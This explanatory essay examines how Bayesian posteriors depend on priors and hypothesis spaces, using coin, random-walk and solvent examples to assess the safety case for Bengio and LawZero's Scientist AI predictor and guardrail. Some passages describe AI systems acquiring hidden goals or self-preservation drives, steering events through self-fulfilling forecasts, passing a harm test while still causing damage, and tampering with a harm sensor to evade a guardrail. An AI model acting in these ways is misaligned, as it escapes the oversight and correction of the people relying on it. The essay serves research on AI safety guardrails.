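# How the Correct Bayesian Posterior Depends on the Prior and on the Hypothesis Space

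## The uniqueness argument and the choices it takes as given

Bayesian inference is a method for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Statisticians use it, for example, to work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. Since 2023 it has also been central to a proposal for safe artificial intelligence by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wants to train an AI system solely to approximate the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to a statement, given a fixed body of data. He and his co-authors argue that this probability is unique, so a system that comes close to it has no room for a goal of its own.

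The posterior probability is unique only once someone has chosen the set of hypotheses and the prior probability of each. People disagree about whether this condition weakens the argument.

### Bayes' rule on a coin

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and nobody knows which. Each value is a hypothesis. The *hypothesis space*, which machine-learning researchers also call the model class, is the set of hypotheses that have nonzero probability before the data are in. The *prior*, written P_0, assigns those probabilities. Someone with no reason to favour any of the values might give each a probability of one third, which is a uniform prior.

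Now the coin lands heads in 7 flips out of 10. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually turned up. If the chance of heads is 0.8, a particular run of seven heads and three tails has probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, about 0.00168. If the chance is 0.5, the figure is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098, and if it is 0.2, the figure is below 0.00001. (Seven heads can fall among ten flips in 120 different orders, but that factor is the same for all three hypotheses and cancels.)

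Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the probabilities after the data, written P_n after n observations:

P_n(hypothesis) = P_0(hypothesis) × likelihood ÷ (the sum of that product over every hypothesis in the space)

The division only makes the results add up to one. With equal priors, the posterior depends only on the likelihoods, and it puts 63% on 0.8, 37% on 0.5 and about 0.2% on 0.2. The chance that the next flip lands heads is the average of the three values weighted by the posterior, 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.2, or 0.69. None of the hypotheses puts the chance of heads at 0.69. The average falls between 0.5 and 0.8 because ten flips are too few to settle which is right.

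The *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how badly one distribution does as a stand-in for another. It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using one distribution when the other is true. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and a hypothesis that puts it at q, the formula is

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Say the coin's true chance is 0.7, so that all three hypotheses are false. With logarithms to base 2, the hypothesis 0.8 loses 0.04 bits per flip, 0.5 loses 0.12 and 0.2 loses 0.84. The least bad of them is 0.8, and as the flips pile up the posterior gathers there, false or not.

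### The Scientist AI

In the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio worried about confident mistakes, because ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit just as well, one of which may be right about a catastrophe. He proposed an AI that would keep all the plausible explanations and weigh them by Bayes' rule. The hypotheses would be computer programs of any length, and the prior would halve with each extra bit of *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a chosen language. He assumed that the set contained the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive.

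By 2025 the worry had widened to include AI systems' goals. AI companies train their chatbots to continue human text and then to give answers that people rate highly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued that a system can pick up human drives such as self-preservation from imitating text, and that rewarding it for its effects on people pushes it toward aims nobody intended. The paper proposed an alternative, the Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but does not act. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm.

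Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal safety case and a press release whose title states the claim, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero limits the claim to the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The claim does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built on top of the predictor.

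The core of the design is a neural network called the *Predictor*, written Q. It takes a statement in ordinary language, with context if needed, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. A chatbot also computes probabilities, but they are probabilities of the next word, and people can be very likely to write a sentence that isn't true. To separate how likely a statement is to be true from how likely people are to write it, LawZero plans to rewrite the training text before using it. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proved theorems enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that a certain source made a certain claim on a certain date. Whether the claim is true becomes a *latent variable*, a quantity the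 model uses to explain the data but never observes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the formal safety case, which has the same parts as the coin example on a much larger scale. Its hypotheses are causal models. Each is in effect a program that supplies, for every statement the system can handle, an equation that determines its truth from the truth of other statements plus some random noise. The prior gives every such model a probability above zero. It is intended to be broad and neutral, and the paper suggests one that gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. The data, D_n, are the rewritten records. The paper also requires *realizability*, meaning that at least one model in the space is correct, and defends this on the ground that natural language, mathematics and code of unrestricted length can express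 every known scientific theory. The prior and data together give the posterior P_n, and the Predictor has to reproduce P_n(y | x), the posterior probability of a statement y in a context x.

### One minimum and no room beside it

Training a neural network means adjusting it to lower a measure of error. Requirement 3.34 in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues prescribes what that measure, J, must look like:

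J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P_n

The error is zero only if Q agrees with P_n on every question the Predictor has to answer. The average KL divergence between P_n's answers and Q's would have this property, provided every question has positive weight in the average. A network that matched P_n on a billion questions but biased its answer to one question about its own shutdown would still have an error above zero.

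Nobody can compute P_n for a space this large, so a usable objective cannot compare the network's distribution with it directly. Bengio and colleagues (2025) pointed to a family of methods, including GFlowNets, that need only the product of prior and likelihood for each theory and reach zero error exactly when the network's distribution is the posterior. They acknowledged that researchers had so far tried these methods only on theories short enough for a small network to generate.

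The argument that a single minimum rules out hidden goals depends on how goals are defined. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues count a system as goal-directed when it breaks a prior symmetry, preferring one outcome to another with all else equal. Having a goal then means having made a choice that could have gone the other way. Ordinary training leaves plenty of room for such choices, because many different networks fit the same data equally well and score the same on the training objective. A network can therefore favor some outcome wherever the data leave the matter open without raising its error. With only one minimum, the same preference raises the error. More computing power then brings the network closer to the target, whereas with today's methods it tends to bring more deception, according to Bengio and colleagues in 2025. They called it critical that each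 query have only one valid probability, because several equally correct answers could let a hidden agentic process manipulate what happens.

They looked for places where this fails and found one in the definition of conditional probability. The probability of y given x is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of x. If x contradicts the data or itself, the ratio is zero over zero and any answer satisfies the training objective. Their remedy is to detect and refuse such questions, and also to refuse questions whose premise is very improbable if harm could result. The 2026 paper's uniqueness claim is therefore that the answer is well defined whenever the prior gives the context and the data together a probability above zero.

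Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder case because more than one can be accurate. A published forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, while a reassuring forecast might have kept it open. A predictor free to choose between these forecasts would be steering events. The training questions in the 2026 design therefore ask for the probability that the bank fails if the system publishes the forecast q. This question has one answer for each q. When several values of q would be accurate if published, ordinary program code outside the Predictor chooses among them by criteria that people can read and audit.

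Uniqueness is only part of Bengio and colleagues' safety case. Training stops before the error reaches zero, and they say that an honest target is not enough in practice to prevent implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. So they also forbid any training signal that depends on what a prediction would bring about, a condition they link to a symmetry property called consequence-invariance, and they prove a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. This bound also depends on the posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the probability that P_n assigns to a specified harm too far above what it would be if the system released nothing. If P_n is badly wrong about a hazard, a predictor can pass this test and still do damage. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether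 P_n accounts for the relevant hazards.

### Three correct answers from the same ten flips

P_n can change with the prior even when the evidence stays the same. In the coin example, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.69 for heads on the next flip. Suppose instead that we believe most coins are fair, and put 90% of the prior on 0.5 and 5% on each of the other values. The flips and the likelihoods are the same, but the products of prior and likelihood are now 0.9 × 0.00098 for the fair coin and 0.05 × 0.00168 for the coin that favours heads. The fair coin then has a posterior probability of 91%, and the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.53.

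Or suppose the hypothesis space excludes 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.8 each have a prior probability of one half. Then the posterior probability of 0.8 is more than 99%, and the prediction is 0.80.

| Prior and hypothesis space | Posterior on 0.2 | Posterior on 0.5 | Posterior on 0.8 | Heads on the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values, a third each | 0.2% | 37% | 63% | 0.69 |
| Three values, 90% on 0.5 | 0.03% | 91% | 9% | 0.53 |
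| Only 0.2 and 0.8, half each | 0.4% | not in the space | 99.6% | 0.80 |

Each row's posterior is the only correct one for its inputs, and one could write a training objective for each that meets Requirement 3.34. If the error is the KL divergence from the target, a network that returns 0.69 has zero error under the uniform prior, but it would have an error of about 0.08 bits on this question if its trainers had put 90% on the fair coin. A network that returns 0.53 would have about the same error under the uniform prior. In every row the objective penalizes any departure from the target, but it cannot determine which row to use.

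Taking 0.5 off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero. Evidence can raise a small prior, but zero times any likelihood is zero, so even a million flips that came out almost exactly half heads would leave the fair coin with a posterior of zero. The last row also shows the highest confidence of the three because its list is short, even though the ten flips fit a fair coin quite well.

The posterior also depends on which flips were recorded. If the record-keeper had left out three of the heads, four heads and three tails would remain, and the uniform prior would lead to a posterior probability of 66% for the fair coin and a predicted probability of 0.56 for heads. The 2026 framework treats the choice of which observation goes into the dataset as a separate variable. A posterior can therefore account for a biased record-keeper, but only to the extent that the prior gives that kind of bias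 some probability.

Gaps of this size can change a decision. If heads stood for an accident and a guardrail blocked any action with a risk above 0.6, it would block the action under the uniform prior and allow it under the prior that favors fair coins.

### Who fixes the inputs

Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the posterior's answer to a query follows from P_0, D_n and the model class, and that it can be wrong when the data are thin or no model in the space is right. They call an answer honest if it does not depend on the consequences of releasing it, so an honest answer can still be wrong. One of the four ingredients they list for the full safety case is that prior and dataset "should function as purely epistemic inputs to the formation of the posterior". They raise a separate concern that somebody could engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior itself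 steers toward harm. The 2025 paper leaves open which language to use for measuring the length of a theory and whether the Bayesian formalism is agnostic enough about the choice of theories. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described the training target to an audience of safety researchers as the Bayesian posterior, "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior".

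Whoever chooses the prior can have a good deal of influence over the prediction. A dealer who has handled thousands of coins might put 90% on 0.5 because of that experience, while a gambler might do the same because he wants other people to underrate heads. After ten flips both priors yield 0.53, and the posterior gives no way to tell which of them chose the prior. If the dealer is wrong about this coin, the prediction contains an error. It is less clear what to call the same shortfall when it serves the gambler. A rule for choosing priors, or a great many more flips, might remove their influence over the prediction. Who or what fixes the prior, the hypothesis space and the data for an AI system of this kind, and does that choice leave room for goals, only for errors, or for neither?

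## The case that a neutral prior leaves no room for goals

LawZero's researchers accept that someone has to choose the prior and that this choice can make the posterior wrong, but they deny that it gives the Predictor a goal. In their view, a goal is a preference about how the world turns out, and people put no such preference into a prior they choose for its breadth and simplicity, without regard to what its predictions will cause. The researchers also point to a formal property, consequence-invariance, which the posterior always has and which many predictors that steer toward an outcome lack.

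### Honesty without a reporting policy

A weather forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30% may announce 50%, because people complain more about getting soaked than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Her announcement depends on her belief and on a policy for reporting it, and that policy serves an aim. Bengio and colleagues chose the Bayesian posterior as their standard of honesty because it involves no such policy. A posterior of 30% on a day when it pours is a mistake, but nobody adjusted it to please or alarm anyone.

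Fornasiere and colleagues make a comparison with physics, pointing out that gravity pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) applied the idea to a very good simulator of the laws of physics, whose predictions we could trust because they do not favour any state of the world. He argued that the posterior is non-agentic in the same sense, both for a finite dataset and in the limit of unlimited data. LawZero contrasts this with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then makes his forecast accurate by throwing the game.

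A disinterested Predictor can still give harmful answers. LawZero says its training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either, because the Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post responding to the 2025 proposal, objects that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" could include building an AI agent to do the job. A neutral prior does not prevent such an answer, and in LawZero's design the guardrail has to catch it.

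### What makes a prior neutral, and where neutrality enters the safety case

A neutral prior is one that people choose on epistemic grounds alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions, under which a model's starting probability depends only on the length of its program. A model that predicts a bank will fail and one that predicts it will survive start with equal probability if their programs are the same length.

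Neither the prior probability nor the likelihood contains a term for what would happen if somebody published the result. A model gains weight by explaining the records and never because believing it would be useful to someone. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe updating as a consequence-blind step. They also expect that under a broad prior the mechanisms able to sustain a difficult, harmful plan will occupy a small part of the model space, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. (A related argument holds that hypotheses containing scheming agents cost extra bits to describe.)

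Their full safety case has four ingredients:

- **A theorem.** Sort predictors into groups with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the networks are freshly initialized, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share. The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R.
- **Rarity.** R has to be tiny. Bengio's illustration in the talk is the board game Go, where perhaps one move in a hundred is good and a win takes about a hundred good moves. Someone moving at random would win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that manipulated people into a catastrophe would also need many coordinated outputs.
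- **No signal from consequences.** Developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor for what its answers would bring about.
- **A neutral target.** The prior and the dataset have to serve as purely epistemic inputs.

The theorem, the rarity claim and the ban on signals all concern how training approaches P_n. They would hold equally for a badly chosen P_n, because the theorem measures danger by P_n's own estimates of harm. Whether P_n itself is free of goals depends on the requirement that it be neutral, which Bengio and colleagues state as an assumption.

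### Shuffling the future

Consequence-invariance is an attempt to define precisely what it means to have no stake in outcomes. The definition uses *worlds*, each of which determines whether every statement about the past and the future is true. The prior is a probability distribution over these worlds. A consequence shuffle, written σ, rearranges the worlds, sending each one to exactly one world. It must leave the past unchanged, including the data, anything that could have caused the data, and the causal models themselves. It must also preserve the prior probability of every set of worlds.

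Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. We can swap each world in which it lands heads with the matching world in which it lands tails, because the two worlds have the same past and the same prior probability. They must differ in everything that follows from the toss, such as whether Ann wins a bet on it. If the coin had a 0.6 chance of heads, the swap would not be a shuffle, because it would move a set of worlds with probability 0.6 onto a set with probability 0.4. Other shuffles permute the random noise that affects future events, or relabel self-fulfilling forecasts that have equal prior probability. The shuffles form a mathematical group, since doing one after another or undoing one gives another shuffle.

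A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if, for every shuffle σ and every question it has to answer,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σy is the statement that holds in exactly the worlds to which σ sends the y-worlds. For the fair coin this means that heads and tails must receive the same probability, and if the two add up to one, each gets 0.5. A predictor that returned 0.7 for heads would break a symmetry between two outcomes with the same past and equal prior probability, which is how Fornasiere and colleagues define having a goal.

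Proposition 5.3 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues states that P_n is always consequence-invariant. The proof takes four steps:

1. By definition, P_n(σy | σx) is P_0(σy and σx and D_n) ÷ P_0(σx and D_n).
2. The data belong to the past, which σ leaves alone, so we can write σD_n in place of D_n.
3. Now σ applies to everything inside each probability. Since it preserves the prior, removing it changes nothing, and the ratio becomes P_0(y and x and D_n) ÷ P_0(x and D_n).
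4. That ratio is P_n(y | x).

The proof works for any prior whatever, because the definition admits only those rearrangements that preserve the prior in use.

The property is also easy to satisfy. A predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would be consequence-invariant and useless. But a freshly initialized network will almost certainly lack the property, because its random errors fall unevenly. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose it on the training process and the objective. An objective that gave a predictor a better score for making heads more likely would violate the requirement. Swapping heads and tails would change the score, because the better score would then go to a predictor that makes tails more likely. They concede that the requirement is difficult to certify by observing a system's behaviour, but think it possible to write an objective that meets it by construction.

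### A walk that forecasts can push

Their main example is a marker on a number line that moves one place left or right at each step. The system publishes its probability that the next step goes right, and the marker then goes right with exactly that probability, as long as the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A forecast outside that range has the same effect as the nearer limit. Every forecast within the range is accurate once published, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. The system could publish 3/4 whenever the marker is left of position 5 and 1/4 whenever it is right of it. The marker would then drift to 5 and stay near it, with every forecast accurate.

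Bengio and colleagues assume that all possible forecasts have equal prior probability. The mirror image of the whole system then preserves the prior. It exchanges right with left and a forecast q with 1 − q. An invariant predictor must therefore give a step right from position z the same probability as a step left from position −z. If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast for a step right exceeds one half, the condition is

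b(−z) = −b(z)

The predictor that steers toward 5 breaks this rule. At position 3 it publishes 3/4, so b(3) = 1/4, and invariance would require b(−3) = −1/4. But −3 is also left of 5, so it publishes 3/4 there too, and b(−3) = 1/4. The same argument excludes every predictor that pulls the marker toward a single position other than 0 from both sides.

The invariance rule allows a pull toward 0. Publishing 1/4 everywhere to the right of 0 and 3/4 everywhere to the left obeys the rule and holds the marker near the centre. A predictor that pulled toward 5 from every positive position and toward −5 from every negative one would also obey it. A second example in the paper puts the marker on a ring and starts it at a random position, which removes the privileged centre. Shuffles can then map any position to any other, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any of them. This result needs no assumption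 about the prior probability of forecasts. How much protection invariance gives in a realistic setting depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave its analysis for later.

### The same walk with a lopsided prior

The result in that example depended heavily on giving the forecasts equal prior probabilities. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system can publish only 3/4 or 1/4 at each position, and that the data give no evidence about which it publishes. With half the prior on each, the posterior chance of a step right is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50. With 90% of the prior on 3/4 and 10% on 1/4, the chance is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

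| Prior on the forecast | Does the mirror image preserve the prior? | Posterior chance of a step right | A predictor that always answers 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 3/4, half on 1/4 | Yes | 0.50 | Fails the test |
| 90% on 3/4, 10% on 1/4 | No | 0.70 | Passes the test |

An answer of 0.70 at every position violates the mirror rule under the even prior. Under the lopsided prior, the mirror image is no longer a shuffle and 0.70 is the posterior, so Proposition 5.3 guarantees that it passes. If the original walk followed that forecast, the marker would move right by an average of 0.4 places per step and be near position 40 after a hundred steps.

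If we went further and put the whole prior on the forecasts that steer the marker to 5, the posterior would be the predictor that the mirror rule excluded, and it would pass. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote to their example that any definition of invariance that P_n satisfies has to depend on the prior. In their main text, they describe the predictor as neutral "only up to the evenness of the prior". They expect an uninformative description-length prior to add symmetries.

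The design addresses this for self-fulfilling forecasts. Each training question specifies the forecast q that the system publishes, so the chance of a step right is q for any q between 1/4 and 3/4, regardless of which forecasts the prior favoured.

That answer doesn't extend to the prior probabilities of the causal models. The models count as part of the past, so no shuffle can exchange one for another, and the posterior is consequence-invariant whether the prior puts 90% or 10% on a given model. A prior can be neutral, in the sense that it was not chosen to serve a goal, without being mathematically even. For example, a preference for short programs may be neutral and still heavily favour one model over another.

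Fornasiere and colleagues consider an ordinary classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to be free of goals. But they consider a classifier to have a preference if its designers artificially double the weight on one class. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30% for that class, or odds of 3 to 7. Training with the double weight would push the answer to odds of 6 to 7, or 46%, and so would doubling the prior odds of the class. Because the outputs match, only the reason for the factor of two distinguishes a preference from an opinion. LawZero's case requires that reason to be epistemic, but neither the shuffles nor the training objective can enforce this.

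### Causal models that fit the same records

The prior probabilities of causal models would matter little if the data always determined which model was right. In the same forum post, the critic argues that passive data cannot do this. If two things are correlated, either may cause the other, something else may cause both, or the way people collected the records may have created the correlation. The critic says that no amount of data can identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions, and that the Scientist AI can learn only associations because it refuses to act.

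Suppose that half of several thousand factories use a certain solvent, and that pipes leak in 30% of the factories that use it and in 10% of the others. On one causal model, the solvent corrodes the pipes. On another, the solvent does nothing, but the factories that use it are exactly the old ones, and old pipes leak more. If nobody recorded the factories' ages, the two models give every record the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative prior weights unchanged. If the solvent were introduced in a randomly chosen factory, the probability of a leak would be 0.3 on the corrosion model and 0.2 on the age model. The overall prediction is 0.25 if the prior weights the models equally, 0.29 if it puts 90% on corrosion, and 0.21 if it puts 10% there. More records of the same kind would not reduce these differences.

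Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some causal models are impossible to tell apart. In their example, one model has mass in kilograms determining mass in pounds and the other has the reverse, and the difference is harmless. In the solvent case, the difference affects a safety decision. A prior based on description length would probably favour corrosion, which needs no hidden variable for age. Its designers could defend that prior without knowing or caring whether anyone sells the solvent, and it could still favour the wrong model.

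A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* replied that causal assumptions are easy to come by, since causes generally precede effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The critic answered that the order of events won't solve much, and that a system relying on what people have written about causes would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

The 2026 design uses both assumptions in some form. It excludes models in which a cause is dated later than its effect. If the solvent came first, that would rule out leaks leading factories to buy it, but it can't rule out the effect of age. The dataset records what people say about causes as testimony. If an engineer reports that the solvent corrodes pipes, how much the posterior shifts depends on the reliability the model assigns to engineers, which depends partly on the prior.

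The critic's claim about actions is too strong, because a system can learn from experiments other people have run. If a company had assigned the solvent to factories at random, the corrosion model would predict leaks in 30% of the treated factories and 10% of the untreated ones, while the age model would predict 20% in both groups. A modest trial would distinguish the two models, and its results could go into the dataset as direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues also propose letting separate, audited code gather information, and setting up toy situations in which published forecasts affect outcomes, so that the records show the effects of publishing. Where nobody has run the trial, the system can only report the 0.21 or 0.29 that its prior implies.

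## The case that enough data removes the prior's influence

More factory records could not settle whether the solvent corrodes pipes, because both causal models fitted every record equally well. But every flip of a coin is evidence about its bias, so after enough flips two people with very different priors will agree. Statisticians usually answer worries about the choice of prior by pointing to this agreement, and since the 1940s they have proved several theorems about when it occurs.

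Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and let the hypothesis space contain every chance of heads from 0 to 1. A common family of priors for this space is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) affects the estimate exactly as a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails would. After k heads in n real flips, the probability of heads on the next one is

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

Beta(1,1) is the uniform prior. Beta(50,50) would suit someone who is fairly sure that the coin is close to fair.

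| Flips | Heads | Estimate from Beta(1,1) | Estimate from Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second estimate falls short of 0.7 by 20 ÷ (100 + n), where n is the number of flips. After a thousand flips the gap is about 0.02, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.6 would treat the two people alike.

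### Four theorems

Joseph Doob proved the first general result in 1949. As Miller (2018) explains in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, the result assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two hypotheses imply the same distribution, so the data can in principle distinguish them, and that the true hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates around the truth with probability 1 as data accumulate. The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian's expected estimate after more data equals their current estimate. Sequences with that property (martingales) converge, and the limit must be the truth because the frequency of every outcome can be learned from unlimited data.

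This "probability 1" is probability under the prior. The theorem allows failure on any set of hypotheses to which the prior gives probability zero, so it holds trivially for someone who puts the whole prior on a single value and is wrong about every coin with a different value. Miller replies that with a sensible prior over finitely many unknown numbers, failure is possible only on a set of zero volume. But he concedes that the theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular hypothesis belongs to that set.

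Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem does apply to particular hypotheses. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) gives its two conditions. First, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small. Second, the data must be able to separate the truth from the rivals, including any mixture of the rivals. If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of the rivals falls to zero exponentially fast. When the numerator and denominator of that probability are both divided by the likelihood of the truth, the second condition makes the numerator shrink exponentially, and the first prevents the denominator from doing the same.

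In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied when two people's probabilities converge, without assuming independent draws. They required the two to agree about which events have probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity. If the two then watch the same data, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, and each of them is certain in advance that it will. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the version for two people who consider the same list of theories but weight it differently. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) priors on a coin's chance of heads meet the condition, but a uniform prior and certainty that the coin is exactly fair do not. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next flip converge, but the person with the uniform prior will always give probability 0 to the claim that the share of heads tends to exactly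 one half, while the other person will always give it 1. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is usually read as a claim about what the two people believe, and their shared belief could be false. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) gives a version tied more closely to what actually happens, in which a sceptic bets against two forecasters. If the forecasters' predictions don't converge, an explicit betting strategy discredits at least one of them.

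The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the data and not on the prior. It applies when the number of unknowns is finite, the likelihood is smooth, the truth lies inside the hypothesis space and the prior is positive around it. For our coin, the width is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n). After 1,000 flips the width is 0.014, and the estimate from the Beta(50,50) prior is still off by 0.018, which is more than the width. After 100,000 flips the width is 0.0014 and the error is 0.0002.

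### From consistency to a bound on harm

A guardrail needs the probability of harm under the true theory, but nobody knows which theory is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses these results to derive an upper bound on that probability.

The first bound assumes independent draws and a countable set of theories, each a distinct distribution, with a positive prior probability on the true one. Doob's exceptional set has prior probability zero, so it cannot contain the truth. The posterior probability of the truth therefore tends to 1, and from some point on it exceeds that of every other theory. The "cautious" theory is the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once the truth has the highest posterior probability, the cautious theory must predict at least as much harm as the truth does, because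 its product is at least as large and its posterior probability is no larger. An action that the cautious theory rates as safe is then at least as safe in reality. The result does not specify how much data this takes.

The second bound does not assume independent draws. Without that assumption, the posterior may not converge on the true theory, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never drops below δ times its prior probability. The guardrail can therefore use a set of theories instead of one. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true theory, and the highest harm predicted by any member is a valid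 upper bound.

Let heads stand for an accident again, and take the earlier prior of 90% on a fair coin and 5% on each alternative, which gave a posterior of 91% on 0.5 and 9% on 0.8. The first method picks the fair coin, because 0.91 × 0.5 is larger than 0.09 × 0.8, and reports a risk of 0.5. If the coin is really the 0.8 one, that risk is too low, and ten flips were not enough to overcome the prior. The second method with α = 0.002 keeps both theories and reports 0.8. Its reported risk is at least the true risk with 95% probability for any of the three coins, because 0.002 is less than the 5% allowed chance of failure times the smallest prior, 0.05 × 0.05.

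The prior still matters here through α, because whoever sets α has to guess the prior probability of a theory they can't identify. Under a description-length prior, a true theory of 100 bits would require an α below 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would then have to consider extremely improbable theories, any one of which could block an action.

Bengio and colleagues (2024) saw this trade-off in a simulation. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The true theory was always one of at most 1,024, all with equal prior weight. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action. With α near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average.

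### Where more data does not help

All of these results need the prior to give some probability to the truth, or at least to hypotheses close to it. Bengio and colleagues (2024) give an example where it doesn't, in which the coin is fair but the prior puts half its weight on a 0.2 probability of heads and half on 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. The odds therefore wander at random, and the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Someone who started with 90% on 0.8 would not come to agree with someone who started with 50%, because both return to their starting probabilities whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal.

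Giving the fair coin even one millionth of the prior would fix this. The coin would start about 20 bits behind and gain 0.32 bits on each rival per flip, so it would catch up after roughly 60 flips.

The 2024 paper gives another question, like the one about the solvent, whose answer still comes from the prior however much data arrives. One theory predicts whether harm occurs, and a second predicts whether somebody records harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same records. If the recording fails, because a sensor breaks or an AI system tampers with it, the data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues propose making α small enough that the cautious set probably contains both theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

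### Convergence to the wrong answer

A coin has one unknown parameter, but an unknown distribution over the whole numbers has infinitely many. In hypothesis spaces this large, the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution as data accumulate, even if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one. David Freedman constructed such a prior in 1963.

A simplified construction shows how that can happen. We flip a fair coin until the first head and record how many flips it took. The count is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. We put half the prior on a decoy, a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, and spread the other half over a series of truncated models, where model k copies the truth but rules out any count above k. Model k differs from the truth by 2⁻ᵏ, so the prior includes models as close to the truth as we like. But we make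 the weight of model k proportional to 2 to the power −4ᵏ.

After 1,000 records the largest count is usually about 10, which refutes the models truncated below it. The remaining truncated models have prior probabilities about a million bits lower than the decoy's, because 4¹⁰ is about a million. The decoy's poor fit has offset only 415 bits of that gap. Further data refute more of the truncated models and widen the gap, so the posterior converges to the decoy. Schwartz's first condition fails here because every truncated model rules out something that can happen, which makes its KL divergence from the truth infinite. If the prior had also given the truth a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the truth's posterior probability would have exceeded the decoy's after about 2,400 records.

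That prior looks contrived, but in 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a problem with a prior that people might actually use. They studied how to estimate an unknown centre from measurements with symmetric errors of unknown shape. The prior for the centre was a bell curve, and the prior for the shape was a Dirichlet process, a standard choice, built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. With continuous data, this has nearly the same effect on the centre as assuming that the errors follow the Cauchy curve. Suppose the true centre is 0 and the errors cluster about 3 units above and 3 units below it. A Cauchy curve fits such data best when its centre is near 2.8 or near −2.8. The posterior concentrates near the one on the side with more measurements so far, and switches whenever the other side gets more.

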